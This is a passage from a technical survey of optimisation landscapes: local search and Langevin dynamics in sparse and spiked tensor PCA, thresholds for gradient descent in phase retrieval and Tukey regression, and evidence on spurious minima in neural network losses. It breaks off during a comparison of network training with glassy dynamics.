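For a sparse spike with s equal non-zero entries, the usual local search swaps coordinates while keeping exactly s of them non-zero. Chen, Sheehan and Zadik used the overlap gap property to prove in 2024 that a broad class of such searches at low temperature fails even at signal strengths far above the algorithmic threshold. For k = 3, n = 10,000 and s = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, recovery is possible with unlimited computing time from λ ≈ 0.07. Simple polynomial-time algorithms work from about 7, and these local searches work only from about 700. Each threshold here is about 100 times the previous one, and the two ratios are equal to each other for all s and k.

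Lovig, Sheehan and colleagues (2025), in *Almost-Optimal Local-Search Methods for Sparse Tensor PCA*, showed that a differently designed local search removes the second gap. They allow any number of non-zero entries and change one coordinate at a time, with a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in place of a fixed limit. The starting point depends on how sparse the spike is:

- When s is at most of order √n, the search starts from two coordinates that both belong to the spike. Trying all pairs of coordinates takes about n² attempts, and one of them must be right.
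- When s is larger, it starts from the vector of all ones. A greedy search prunes coordinates until a constant correlation with the spike appears, and another local search completes the recovery.
- When the non-zero entries can be 1 or −1, the vector of all ones carries no information. For odd k, the search starts from the smoothed solution of the homotopy method, which has a correlation of at least about n^{−1/4}. For even k, Lovig and colleagues know of no equally simple start in this case.

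For spikes with signs, they also changed the rule for accepting a move. The improvement in the objective must exceed a random Gaussian threshold drawn afresh at each step, whereas an ordinary greedy search accepts any improvement. This randomness makes the noise in successive decisions independent, which allows an exact analysis of the path.

These searches make local moves, but their success depends on either starting from points that carry information about the spike or exhaustively trying small starting points. They do not show what a local method can do from a uniformly random start.

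### Averaging along a single trajectory

Das and Schramm proved in October 2026 that a uniformly random start is enough if the method keeps an average of its own path. One of their two papers treats spikes with entries ±1 and Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly resamples one sign at random. The other treats the sphere and Langevin dynamics. For odd k, the method on the sphere has three steps:

1. Run Langevin dynamics from a uniformly random start at a very high temperature, with β₀ of about n^{−(k−1)/2}/λ, for a time of about n^{2k−2}.
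2. Average all the positions that σ visited and rescale the average to the sphere.
3. Run Langevin dynamics from there at a constant temperature. A constant time is enough, and the estimate remains good for any polynomial time after that.

If λ is above a constant times n^{(k−2)/4}, the correlation between the final σ and u tends to one, and the probability of failure is at most about e^{−√n}.

The high-temperature run is almost pure random motion, so no single position reveals anything about u. But the small β₀ tilts the long-run distribution slightly towards lower losses. Without the tilt, the average position is zero. To first order in β₀, the tilt moves it in the direction of the average downhill gradient over the whole sphere, which for k = 3 is the direction of the partial trace. The long average thus computes the same starting point as the methods of 2017 and 2019, without any sampling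 of independent points. For general odd k, its correlation with the spike is of order λn^{−(k−1)/4}. Inserting this into the escape condition gives

λm₀^{k−2} ≈ (λ/n^{(k−2)/4})^{k−1},

which is of order one exactly at the algorithmic threshold.

The running time is long because the tilt is small. For k = 3, n = 10,000 and λ = 10, β₀ is about 10^{−5}, and the average position is about 10^{−7} times as long as σ. The random fluctuations of an average over time T shrink like 1/√T, so they fall to about 10^{−8} at T = n⁴ = 10^{16}, the time in the theorem.

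The low-temperature run poses another difficulty. Once the correlation exceeds about λ^{−1/(k−1)}, the signal's pull is stronger than the noise can be anywhere on the sphere, and recovery follows. For k = 3 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the starting point already satisfies this for λ above n^{1/3} ≈ 22. Between 10 and 22 it does not, and the path might in principle run into one of the many minima of the noise. Das and Schramm exclude this with an argument they call reverse planting:

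1. The starting point depends on the noise only through its average gradient, which is independent of the rest of the noise.
2. They imagine running the same procedure on noise alone. The path then has no connection to u, which could be any direction, so the noise's push towards u or away from it is only of order n^{−1/2} throughout.
3. They transfer this estimate to the real data. The cost of the transfer grows with the amount of signal that has acted along the path, so they stop it when the correlation reaches λ^{−1/(k−1)}. Up to that point the cost is low enough.

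For even k, the average position gives no information about the spike, again because σ and −σ have the same loss. The algorithm instead averages the matrix σσᵀ, and the top eigenvector of that average has constant correlation with the spike. A version that works for every k appends a 1 to σ before forming the matrix, so that one matrix contains the averages of σ and σσᵀ. This version needs a high-temperature run of length about n^{2k}.

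The method runs in polynomial time but is far from practical. For spikes with entries ±1, the high-temperature run takes about n^{3k} operations, compared with n^k for spectral methods. With k = 3 and n = 10,000, the run takes 10^{36} operations and spectral methods take 10^{12}, while the partial trace takes only 10⁸ additions. Das and Schramm believe that their analysis overestimates the running time because it requires such a high temperature. Whether a faster version exists is an open problem.

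### Rough landscapes and local methods

These results show that local methods can succeed on rough landscapes. The tensor and its loss are the same as before, and at λ = n^{1/4} the number of bad minima near the equator is still exponential in n. The high-temperature run moves over these minima without settling in them, and the low-temperature run starts outside the band that contains them.

The conjecture about plain Langevin dynamics remains open, because it concerns a single run at fixed temperature whose output is its current position. Das and Schramm believe that averaging is necessary below n^{(k−2)/2}, and that gradually lowering the temperature from a random start would fail. At high temperature the current position is almost uncorrelated with the spike, and at low temperature a run that starts from such a position should remain trapped. Proving this would settle the conjecture for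 a uniform start, but they think arguments based on free energy wells cannot prove it.

How local the new method is depends on the definition. It uses only gradients along one path and stores one additional vector, and the algorithm itself does not use the formula for the tensor loss. But the stored vector approximates a linear function of the data that a user could compute directly. The result therefore does not change what is known about the simplest kind of descent. That method has difficulty because it must act on the gradient at one point at a time, where the noise hides the signal, although the same gradients combined over the sphere contain enough information to find it.

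### Several spikes

With several spikes, it also matters which spike descent finds. *Langevin Dynamics for High-Dimensional Optimization* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2026) studies a fixed number of perpendicular spikes u₁, u₂, … with strengths λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … that are constant in n. The method optimises one estimate per spike and keeps the estimates perpendicular to one another. The observer sees M independent tensors, and averaging them has the same effect as multiplying every strength by √M. The single-spike condition λ > n^{(k−2)/2} thus becomes M > n^{k−2}.

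For k ≥ 3, Langevin dynamics from a random start recovers the strongest spike once M exceeds n^{k−2} by any small power of n, so the other spikes do not make it harder to find. Two further conditions apply. For odd k, the first estimate must start with a positive correlation with u₁. The strongest spike must also be sufficiently stronger than the next one:

λ₁ > C(η√(ln η))^{k−2}·λ₂, for a success probability of 1 − 1/η,

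where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. For a 90% chance of success, the factor multiplying C is about 15 for k = 3 and 230 for k = 4.

The separation between spike strengths is necessary because the estimate's correlation with a spike grows faster when the spike is stronger, but also when the starting correlation, which is random, is larger. If the strengths are close, an estimate that starts nearer to a weaker spike can become strongly correlated with it first. A large enough ratio of strengths makes this unlikely.

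The dynamics finds the spikes one after another, in order of strength. Once the first estimate has a sizeable correlation with u₁, its correlations with the other spikes become negligible, and so do the other estimates' correlations with u₁. The second estimate's correlation with u₂ can then grow. Ben Arous and colleagues call this sequential elimination. For odd k, the theorem covers only the spikes whose estimates start out positively correlated with them, which is half of the spikes on average.

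The theorem requires M of order n^{k−1} to recover all these spikes, and a similar separation between each pair of successive strengths. With k = 3 and n = 10,000, this is 10⁸ tensors, compared with slightly more than 10⁴ for the strongest spike alone. Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the difference to their proof technique. Their companion papers show that gradient flow and stochastic gradient descent, which uses a fresh tensor at each step, recover all the spikes without any separation between strengths. Both methods use about as many samples as a single spike requires, though they don't necessarily recover the spikes in order of strength.

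When a matrix has several spikes of equal strength, rotating the spikes among themselves leaves the signal unchanged, so the individual directions are not identifiable and Langevin dynamics recovers only the subspace they span. For tensors of order three or more, such a rotation changes the signal, so the individual directions remain identifiable even at equal strength.

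## Simulations and counts in phase retrieval and regression

The spiked models add Gaussian noise to a planted signal, so the loss, its slope and its curvature at any fixed point are jointly Gaussian. Most losses in machine learning are instead sums over data points, and their randomness comes from the limited number of data points and is not Gaussian. Phase retrieval and robust regression have losses of this kind and are simple enough to analyse and simulate.

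### Phase retrieval

Many detectors, such as those used in X-ray crystallography, record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. Phase retrieval is the task of reconstructing the signal from these intensities. In the real-valued version, the signal is a unit vector u in n dimensions. The observer knows M random vectors xᵢ with independent standard Gaussian entries and the absolute values |yᵢ|, where yᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, u⟩. Because the signs of the yᵢ are missing, u can be recovered only up to sign. The sample ratio α = M/n plays the role that signal strength plays in spiked PCA.

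Descent minimises, over unit vectors σ,

L(σ) = Σᵢ (ŷᵢ² − yᵢ²)², where ŷᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, σ⟩.

The measurements contain no noise, so u and −u have zero loss. In the limit of large n, no method beats a random guess when α is below 0.5. Exact recovery is possible in principle above 1, and approximate message passing achieves it above 1.13.

If σ has correlation m with u, each term in the loss averages 4(1 − m²), a quadratic signal like that of the spiked matrix. It has no slope on the equator but curves downward towards u and −u. With a finite data set, the loss fluctuates around this average. The fluctuations roughen the landscape, but they matter less as α grows. If the spiked-model picture holds, the threshold minima (the flattest and most numerous ones) should become saddles with a downward direction towards u at one value of α, and the last bad minima should disappear at a larger value.

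### A plateau and an escape

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, looked for this mechanism in simulations of gradient descent with small steps. To measure the loss of the threshold minima, they first replaced the observed values with random ones unrelated to the vectors xᵢ, so that there was no u to find. The loss slowly settled at a positive value that depends on α.

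With the true data and n = 16,384, the loss approached the same value. At α = 6 it stayed there. At α = 12 only some runs escaped, after a long time, and at α = 18 and 24 the loss quickly fell to zero.

They then followed the eigenvalues of the Hessian during a run with n = 2,048 and α = 10. For about 1,210 steps, the lower eigenvalues moved as one bulk. When the loss reached the plateau value, the smallest eigenvalue separated from the others and became more negative, and σ moved along the corresponding eigenvector to the signal.

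Further runs with n from 512 to 8,192 tested whether this was a BBP transition. When the loss crossed the plateau value, the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues was tiny for small α and grew steadily above a certain α. The correlation between the lowest eigenvector and u rose from zero at about the same α, and its fluctuations between runs peaked there, more sharply for larger n. The transition point shifted with n.

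A formula for the transition in infinite dimensions requires the joint distribution of ŷᵢ and yᵢ at the threshold minima. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimated this distribution using the replica method with the simplest form of replica symmetry breaking, and obtained a threshold of α ≈ 13.8. But in their simulations, the success rate passed 50% before α reached about 7. The simulations ranged from 125,000 runs at n = 32 to 500 runs at n = 8,192. The researchers could not explain the gap and did not know whether it would persist as n grows.

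### A direction that descent loses

*From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024) found an explanation by studying the Hessian from the start of descent, not only at the plateau. The paper divides each term of the loss by 1 + yᵢ². Without this normalisation, a few measurements with very large |yᵢ| can create strongly negative eigenvalues, and the bulk of the spectrum has no sharp lower edge. This may be why the earlier simulations showed no separate eigenvalue at the start.

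With the normalised loss, each measurement adds wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ to the Hessian, with the weight

wᵢ = (12ŷᵢ² − 4yᵢ²)/(1 + yᵢ²).

Constraining to the sphere shifts all eigenvalues by the same amount. The weight is negative when |yᵢ| is more than √3 times |ŷᵢ|. This is most likely for measurements with large |yᵢ|, whose vectors xᵢ lean towards u or −u. The downward curvature is therefore strongest in the direction of the signal.

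At a random start, ŷᵢ and yᵢ are independent Gaussians, so the Hessian's spectrum can be calculated. Above α = 1.13, the smallest eigenvalue lies outside the bulk, and its eigenvector has a non-vanishing correlation with u. This threshold matches that of message passing only by coincidence, because it depends on the loss. With 0.1 + yᵢ² as the divisor, the threshold is about 2.16.

This direction can disappear during descent. Descent lowers the loss by making |ŷᵢ| match |yᵢ|, and it can do this for many measurements while σ stays perpendicular to u. For a measurement with yᵢ = 2, the weight rises from −2.6 at ŷᵢ = 0.5 to 6.4 at ŷᵢ = 2. The measurements that created downward curvature towards u then create upward curvature.

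To find when the threshold minima have a downward direction, Bonnaire and colleagues kept descent on the equator by removing the component of σ along u after every step. After 60,000 steps, σ had reached a plateau. They inserted the resulting pairs (ŷᵢ, yᵢ) into the infinite-size formula and obtained a threshold of α = 6.55. The replica method gave 6.9, and they expect a more refined replica calculation to reduce the difference. Neither number is comparable with the 2020 value of 13.8, which is for the loss without normalisation.

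For infinite n, the behaviour thus depends on α in three regimes. Below α ≈ 1.13, neither the start nor the threshold minima have a direction towards the signal. Between 1.13 and 6.55, the direction exists at the start but disappears after a finite time, so descent ends in bad minima. At α ≈ 5.05, for example, it disappears at time 3, whereas the starting correlation with the signal needs a time of order ln n to become large. Above 6.55, the threshold minima are saddles and descent escapes from them.

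The combined matrix and tensor model has no middle regime, because the signal's curvature on the equator has the same strength relative to the semicircle at every loss. A separate eigenvalue is therefore present either throughout the descent or never. In phase retrieval, by contrast, the shape of the bulk and the signal's contribution both change as σ fits the data.

### Why finite systems succeed early

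The middle regime explains why simulations do better than the infinite-size threshold. While the downward direction exists, the correlation grows roughly like

m(t) ≈ e^{ct}/√n,

where c depends on the curvature. As in the spiked matrix, reaching a sizeable correlation takes a time of order ln n, here about (ln n)/(2c), which is infinite in the limit. At finite n, descent escapes the equator if the correlation gets there before the direction disappears.

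Suppose the correlation can grow by a factor of 1,000 before the direction disappears. A typical start with n = 2,048 has a correlation of about 0.02 and needs to grow by a factor of only about 45, so it escapes easily. The infinite-size behaviour would appear only for n well above a million. Each additional unit of time the direction lasts multiplies the necessary n by a constant factor.

Bonnaire and colleagues show one such run at n = 2,048 and α = 3.1, less than half the infinite-size threshold. The loss levelled off as usual, but by then the correlation had reached about 0.4 in absolute value. At that distance from the equator there was still a downward direction, and σ then reached −u. Over sizes from 256 to 8,192, the α needed for a given success rate rose in proportion to ln n, as this explanation implies.

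They also changed the starting point while keeping the same loss, holding σ on the equator for 60,000 steps before releasing it. The success curves for n = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 then met at α ≈ 5.5. Holding σ there uses up the favourable early phase, so this procedure should approximate large n better. It requires knowing u, so it is useful only for studying descent.

In the opposite experiment, descent started from the lowest eigenvector of the Hessian at a random point, which can be computed from the data. The correlation of this start with u does not shrink as n grows, and descent recovered the signal from α ≈ 2.14. For α between 1.13 and 2.14, it ended at points with an intermediate correlation. Bad but partly informative minima therefore also exist away from the equator in this range.

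### Counting minima of a sum over data

Simulations show where descent ends but do not count the minima it avoids. In February 2026, two groups published Kac–Rice calculations for losses of this type, building on formulas from 2020 and 2025. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli, 2026) applies the method to phase retrieval at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) proves theorems for a wide class of losses and tests them on regression.

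The difficulty is that the slope and the Hessian are no longer Gaussian. Both groups get round it by first fixing the pairs (ŷᵢ, yᵢ) for all data points. In phase retrieval, each xᵢ then still has n − 2 free Gaussian components, those perpendicular to σ and u. Given the pairs, the slope in these directions is Gaussian and the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum is known. The remaining average runs over all possible distributions ν of the pairs. For critical points with correlation m, the exponent of the average count is the largest value, over all allowed ν, of

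½(1 + ln α) + ½ ln(1 − m²) − ½ ln E_ν[ℓ′²] + κ(ν) − αD(ν).

Here ℓ is the loss of one data point and ℓ′ is its derivative with respect to ŷ. As with the spiked tensor, there are terms for the volume, ½ ln(1 − m²), for the zero slope, −½ ln E_ν[ℓ′²], and for the determinant of the Hessian, κ(ν). The new term, −αD(ν), accounts for the low probability of an unusual distribution ν. D(ν) is the relative entropy between ν and the Gaussian distribution that the pairs have at a point chosen independently of the data. The probability that M pairs follow ν instead is about e^{−MD(ν)}.

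The allowed distributions ν are those with no slope towards u and, if one counts at a fixed loss, with an average loss equal to that value. Minima on the equator need an unusual ν, because there |ŷᵢ| closely follows |yᵢ| even though σ carries no information about u. A given departure from the typical distribution becomes less likely as α grows, which tends to eliminate these minima.

Counting minima exactly would require computing the probability that no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative. Maillard and colleagues instead count the critical points where at most a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues are negative and the curvature in the direction of u is not negative. Every local minimum satisfies both conditions, so this count is an upper bound on the number of minima. Where it is exponentially small, almost no data set has any minima.

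Without the second condition, the exponent on the equator stays positive at every finite α, because the average loss is constant there and even tiny fluctuations create exponentially many critical points. The signal's curvature turns these points into saddles but does not remove them, as happens with a quadratic signal in the Gaussian models.

### Minima that turn out to be saddles

Most of the results by Maillard and colleagues use the divisor 0.01 + yᵢ². The uninformative minima on the equator lie in a band of losses that narrows as α grows. The upper bound falls below zero at α ≈ 7.49, and beyond this value there are no such minima.

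The true transition should come earlier, because the two conditions ignore single eigenvalues outside the bulk. Maillard and colleagues used the predicted distribution of pairs to calculate whether such an eigenvalue exists. The points with the highest loss acquire a downward direction towards the signal at α ≈ 2.76, and those with the lowest loss at 4.39. At α = 6.5, the bound still gives about e^{0.007n} points, but according to the calculation a typical one has a negative eigenvalue and so is not a minimum. This is consistent with the second condition, because the eigenvector is only partly aligned with u and the curvature along u can be positive.

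As in the combined matrix and tensor model, the instability starts at the top of the landscape and spreads downwards. The value 4.39 is an estimate of where the last minima disappear, not a proven limit, because the calculation concerns the typical eigenvalue. In the spiked tensor model, an exponentially small share of critical points can remain minima after the typical ones have become saddles.

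Maillard and colleagues compared the predicted minima with those that descent reaches at n = 512. They held the correlation at a chosen value for up to 60,000 steps and then released σ, with 1,000 to 2,400 runs per setting. At correlations near 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the minima reached had an average loss inside the predicted band and close to that of the most numerous minima. At α = 3.5 and 4.5, the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues and the joint distribution of ŷᵢ and yᵢ also agreed with the predictions, including in the tails.

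This supports but does not prove the working hypothesis that descent gets trapped in the most numerous minima. Nobody has calculated the basins of attraction, and flat minima exist over a range of losses here too.

The counts also show that, with the divisor 1 + yᵢ² and α = 3, minima with half the typical loss exist only at nonzero correlation with u, although most minima, counted regardless of loss, lie on the equator. When α and the correlation are both large enough, there are no critical points except at the signal.

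### Predicted and observed thresholds

The table compares the values of α at which descent from the equator begins to succeed in simulations with those predicted for infinite n.

| Divisor in the loss | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.8 (replica method) | most runs succeed by about 7 (random starts) |
| 1 + yᵢ² | 6.9 (replica method), 6.55 (sampled minima), 5.94 (average count) | about 5.5 (held on the equator first) |
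| 0.1 + yᵢ² | 4.65 (sampled minima) | about 4.5 (held on the equator first) |
| 0.01 + yᵢ² | between 2.76 and 4.39 (average count) | about 4.0 (finite-size analysis) |

The predictions agree well with the simulations for the two smaller divisors. For 1 + yᵢ², the three predictions differ by almost 1, and all lie above the simulated value. Separate runs at n = 512 with this loss gave an even lower transition, between 4.15 and 5.20, but the success rate rose so gradually that the exact position depends on how the transition is defined. Decreasing the step size tenfold moved the simulated value only from 5.5 to about 5.65, so the step size does not explain the difference.

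The predictions are less accurate for starts that already correlate with u. Descent then succeeds at a smaller α, as expected, but the simulated boundary lies clearly below the calculated one. Part of the reason is that failed runs drift to minima closer to the signal than their starting points. Using the final correlation of these runs reduces the gap without closing it. Maillard and colleagues suspect that finite-size effects and the use of average counts also contribute to the gap, and they expect typical counts to give a lower threshold.

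### Tukey regression

Montanari and Saeed's theorems cover losses that depend on the data through the projections ⟨xᵢ, σ⟩, where σ can be any vector and not only a unit one. Their example is linear regression with outliers. The observations are yᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, u⟩ + noise, and each residual t = ⟨xᵢ, σ⟩ − yᵢ contributes the Tukey loss

ℓ(t) = (1 − (1 − t²)³)/6 for |t| ≤ 1, and 1/6 for |t| > 1.

For small residuals, this loss is close to the usual t²/2. It is flat beyond |t| = 1, so outliers there contribute nothing to the gradient. The flatness also makes the loss non-convex, and it can have bad local minima.

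Montanari and Saeed proved an upper bound on the growth rate of the average number of local minima, and reduced it from a search over all distributions to an optimisation over a few numbers. They also proved that the rate is negative above a constant sample ratio, except at one combination of properties. All local minima within a fixed distance of u therefore have the same estimation error and loss in the limit, apart from some degenerate points that the theorem excludes. They call this "rate trivialization", and expect that only one such minimum exists but have not proved it.

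The result typically applies when the loss averaged over all possible data has a single minimum. Phase retrieval has two, at u and −u, so it doesn't fit this simplest case. Earlier general theorems required M to grow like n ln n, but here a constant multiple of n is enough.

The proven constant is large. At the noise level in their simulations, about ±0.35 for 98% of the data points and ten times as large for the rest, their explicit condition holds only for α above about 1,200. They base a conjecture for the true threshold on equations for the error and the Hessian at the expected minimum. In these equations, the lower edge of the Hessian's bulk falls to zero as α decreases to about 5, and below that value the equations have no stable solution. In simulations with 10,000 data points, the smallest eigenvalue at the point where descent ended also came very close to zero near α = 5.

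They tested the conjecture with n = 200 by running descent from 30 random starts on each of 30 data sets, at each combination of sample ratio and noise level. If the landscape has one accessible minimum, all 30 runs on a data set should end at the same point. They recorded the largest distance between any two endpoints and the number of separate clusters. Both measures changed sharply near the conjectured threshold, with the runs ending at the same point above it and at many different points below it. In single data sets with n = 1,000, the endpoints drew together as α rose from 2.5 to 5.

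Above the threshold, the predicted estimation error and loss also matched the results of descent at n = 500, averaged over 100 runs. Below the threshold, the predictions were only approximate because rare data sets dominate the average count.

Even well above the threshold, the upper bound allows bad minima far from u, because most residuals there exceed 1 and the loss is nearly flat. Montanari and Saeed expect these minima to have a much higher loss. Their experiment did not explore this region because its starting points lay on the unit sphere, within a distance of 2 from u.

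### What finite simulations leave open

In Tukey regression the predictions are already accurate at n = 500, but in phase retrieval the observed threshold depends on ln n, which rises only from 5.5 to 9.0 between n = 256 and n = 8,192. That range is too narrow to distinguish a threshold that keeps growing with ln n from one that levels off at 6.55. Only the calculation for the threshold minima implies that it levels off. If it does, gradient descent needs a number of measurements proportional to n, without the additional powers of ln n required in the proofs for random starts that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite.

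Holding σ on the equator first reduces this problem, but the points it reaches are not exactly critical, because a small slope towards u remains. The claim that the procedure has the same large-n limit as a random start also depends on the theory being tested. The remaining difference between 5.5 and the predictions could come from the system size, the approximations in the predictions, or both.

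The counts, by contrast, are accurate only when n is large. At α = 6.5, the exponent of 0.007 gives about 36 points at n = 512, but this estimate neglects slower-growing factors that can easily change it severalfold. Agreement between counts and simulations at this size is therefore stronger evidence for the predicted properties of the minima than for their predicted number.

Repeated starts are also likely to miss minima with small basins of attraction. With 30 starts on each of 30 data sets, a minimum that attracts one start in 10,000 would be missed about 90% of the time.

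## Evidence from neural networks

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers mostly trained small networks, and training often failed. Many moved to methods with convex losses, which have no bad minima. Researchers later noticed that repeated training runs of larger networks ended with very similar performance. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain this with the counts of minima for pure noise.

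### Networks as spin glasses

They studied a fully connected network with one output and ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path contributes its input times the weights along it if every ReLU on the way is active, and nothing otherwise. With H layers of weights, every term contains H weights, so the output looks like a tensor of order H summed against a vector of weights. To make it exactly that, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that:

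- every path has its own independent Gaussian input;
- every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input;
- most weights are redundant, so that a network with far fewer distinct weights is almost as accurate;
- these distinct weights are spread evenly over the network, so that every product of H of them occurs equally often;
- the squared weights have a fixed sum, which puts them on a sphere.

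The assumptions are strong. A network with 100 inputs, 500 hidden units and one output has 50,000 paths, so the model has 50,000 independent inputs instead of 100. The model has 224 weights instead of the network's 50,500.

Under these assumptions the loss is the spiked tensor loss with k = H and λ = 0, which physicists call a spherical spin glass. For H = 3, all but an exponentially small share of its minima have a loss within 1.5% of the global minimum. Choromanska and colleagues predicted that poor minima become exponentially rare as networks grow, and argued that searching for the global minimum is pointless because it takes exponential time and often leads to overfitting.

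"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" (Choromanska et al., 2015) reports training 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The spread of the final test losses narrowed with width, as it did with dimension in simulated spin glasses. In the trained networks that were checked, at most about 1% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative, so descent had ended at or near minima. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, which fits the claim that finding the exact global minimum matters little for performance on new data.

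But these networks had a single hidden layer, so H = 2. The theory then maps their loss to a matrix problem, which has two minima and no band of minima. The experiment shows that wider networks end at more similar losses, but it does not test the predicted band. The losses at different widths also became comparable only after rescaling by a fitted curve.

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called some of the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether researchers could drop them. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the labels disappear from the simplified loss, so a network trained to recognise digits would have the same landscape as one trained on random labels. In spiked-model terms, there is no spike, so no minimum is informative, and the theory cannot explain why networks with low loss give correct answers.

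Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, tested the assumption about active paths. If it held, every neuron would be active on about the same share of the data. This was roughly true of a fully connected network with random weights and random inputs, but in networks trained to at least 97% accuracy on digits, the share varied widely between neurons. They also extended the theory from ReLU to any activation function and found the same exponents for the number of critical points. This removes an arbitrary restriction, but it also means that the exponents cannot reflect the choice of activation, which strongly affects training in practice. They also cited measurements of real networks in which the Hessian has several large outliers and many eigenvalues near zero, unlike the semicircular spectrum of a spin glass.

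*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended the analogy to networks in which some connections skip layers, using similar assumptions. Because paths through these networks have different lengths, the result is a spin glass with noise tensors of several orders. Most later theoretical work studied planted models such as the spiked tensor instead of deriving a spin glass from a network.

### Deep linear networks

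A linear network has no activation function, so its output is the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that with one hidden layer every local minimum is global, and they conjectured the same for deeper networks. Kawaguchi proved this for any depth and any widths, under mild conditions on the data, and showed that every other critical point is a saddle.

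Depth changes the saddles, however. With one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction of negative curvature. With two or more hidden layers, some saddles have none. A network with one weight per layer and a target of 1 shows the difference:

- With two weights, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is about ½ − w₁w₂ near the origin. The origin has downward curvature, like the equator of the spiked matrix.
- With three weights, the loss is about ½ − w₁w₂w₃ there. It has neither slope nor curvature at the origin, like the signal of a spiked tensor with k = 3 on the equator.

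If gradient flow starts with every weight at 0.01, the weights reach 0.7 after about 4.6 units of time in the two-layer case and about 99 in the three-layer case. Neither landscape has a bad minimum, so the delay comes entirely from the flatness of the landscape near the starting point.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by again assuming that paths are active at random and independently of the data, which makes the network linear on average. The measurements by Baskerville and colleagues are evidence against this assumption in trained networks.

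### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

Without that assumption, bad minima appear even in very small networks. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies a student network trained to reproduce the labels that a teacher network gives to Gaussian inputs. Both networks sum the outputs of their ReLU neurons, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. The loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so it contains no noise. A student with as many neurons as the teacher can reach zero loss.

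Safran and Shamir proved that suboptimal local minima exist when both networks have the same number of neurons, for every number from 6 to 20. Nobody had a formula for the minima, so they let gradient descent find candidates and proved that a true minimum lies next to each:

1. They ran gradient descent until the slope was almost zero, at a point with a loss well above zero.
2. With exact arithmetic, they bounded the slope from above, the smallest curvature from below and the third derivatives from above.
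3. These bounds imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself. The lowest point inside the sphere is therefore a local minimum.
4. The loss cannot fall to zero within so small a distance, so this minimum is not global.

They also measured how often descent ends in such a minimum, with 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes.

| Teacher neurons | Same number in student | One extra | Two or more extra (up to 20 in total) |
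|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

These minima are suboptimal but still informative. In the one found for six neurons, five student neurons each nearly match a teacher neuron and lean slightly towards the sixth teacher neuron, while the remaining student neuron points away from it. The loss is 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for the best constant prediction, so the student still explains about 97.5% of the variation in the labels. For 20 neurons, it explains about 99%.

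*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) sorts the minima of these teacher-student networks into families according to how many student neurons point against a teacher neuron. Each family has its own loss, so the losses of trapped runs fall into separate levels rather than the narrow band of a spin glass. These minima come from the architecture alone, whereas the bad minima of the spiked tensor come from noise.

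### What extra neurons do

A short calculation suggests why one extra neuron can eliminate a minimum. Moving a single neuron changes the network's output, and the squared size of that change adds a positive term to the curvature of the loss. If two copies that share the neuron's output replace it and move in opposite directions, their effects on the output cancel to first order, so the positive term disappears. The remaining curvature comes from the network's current errors and is often called the residual curvature. If it is negative in some direction, the minimum has become a saddle.

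Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that adding a single neuron turns a non-global minimum into a saddle, under technical conditions that they checked numerically. The larger network can still have new minima. Safran and Shamir had found one with eight teacher and nine student neurons, in which two student neurons point away from the same teacher neuron. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, used the symmetries of the problem to prove that extra neurons turn symmetric spurious minima into saddles. Less symmetric minima require more extra neurons.

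Widening a network does not remove every spurious minimum, though. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with positive output weights and weight vectors that lie in a plane can have a spurious minimum at any width from three neurons up. In the three-neuron example, one neuron has positive residual curvature, so splitting it into many copies that point the same way still leaves a minimum. That minimum is flat because output weight can shift between the copies without changing the loss. The remedy in the title is to add connections that skip the hidden layer.

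Wide networks can thus have bad minima that gradient descent from a random start seldom finds, much like the surviving minima of the combined matrix and tensor model. The evidence that descent seldom finds them comes from experiments with at most 20 neurons, and nobody has measured the basins of attraction in large networks.

### Training compared with glassy dynamics

If a network's loss resembled a spin glass, training should behave like descent in one. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Comparing Dynamics* by training four networks on images: a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units, a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, and ResNet18, a residual network with about 20 million weights. For comparison, they solved the dynamical equations of a pure-noise model with k = 3, started from a random point and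 then held at low temperature.

They recorded the loss and the mean-square displacement, the average squared change in the weights between a time t_w and a later time t_w + t. In an aging system such as a glass, this displacement depends on t_w as well as t, and it has a plateau that indicates how tightly the system is confined before it moves on.

Training of the large networks went through three stages:

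1. The loss stayed almost constant while the weights explored.
2. The loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the weights aged as in a glass.
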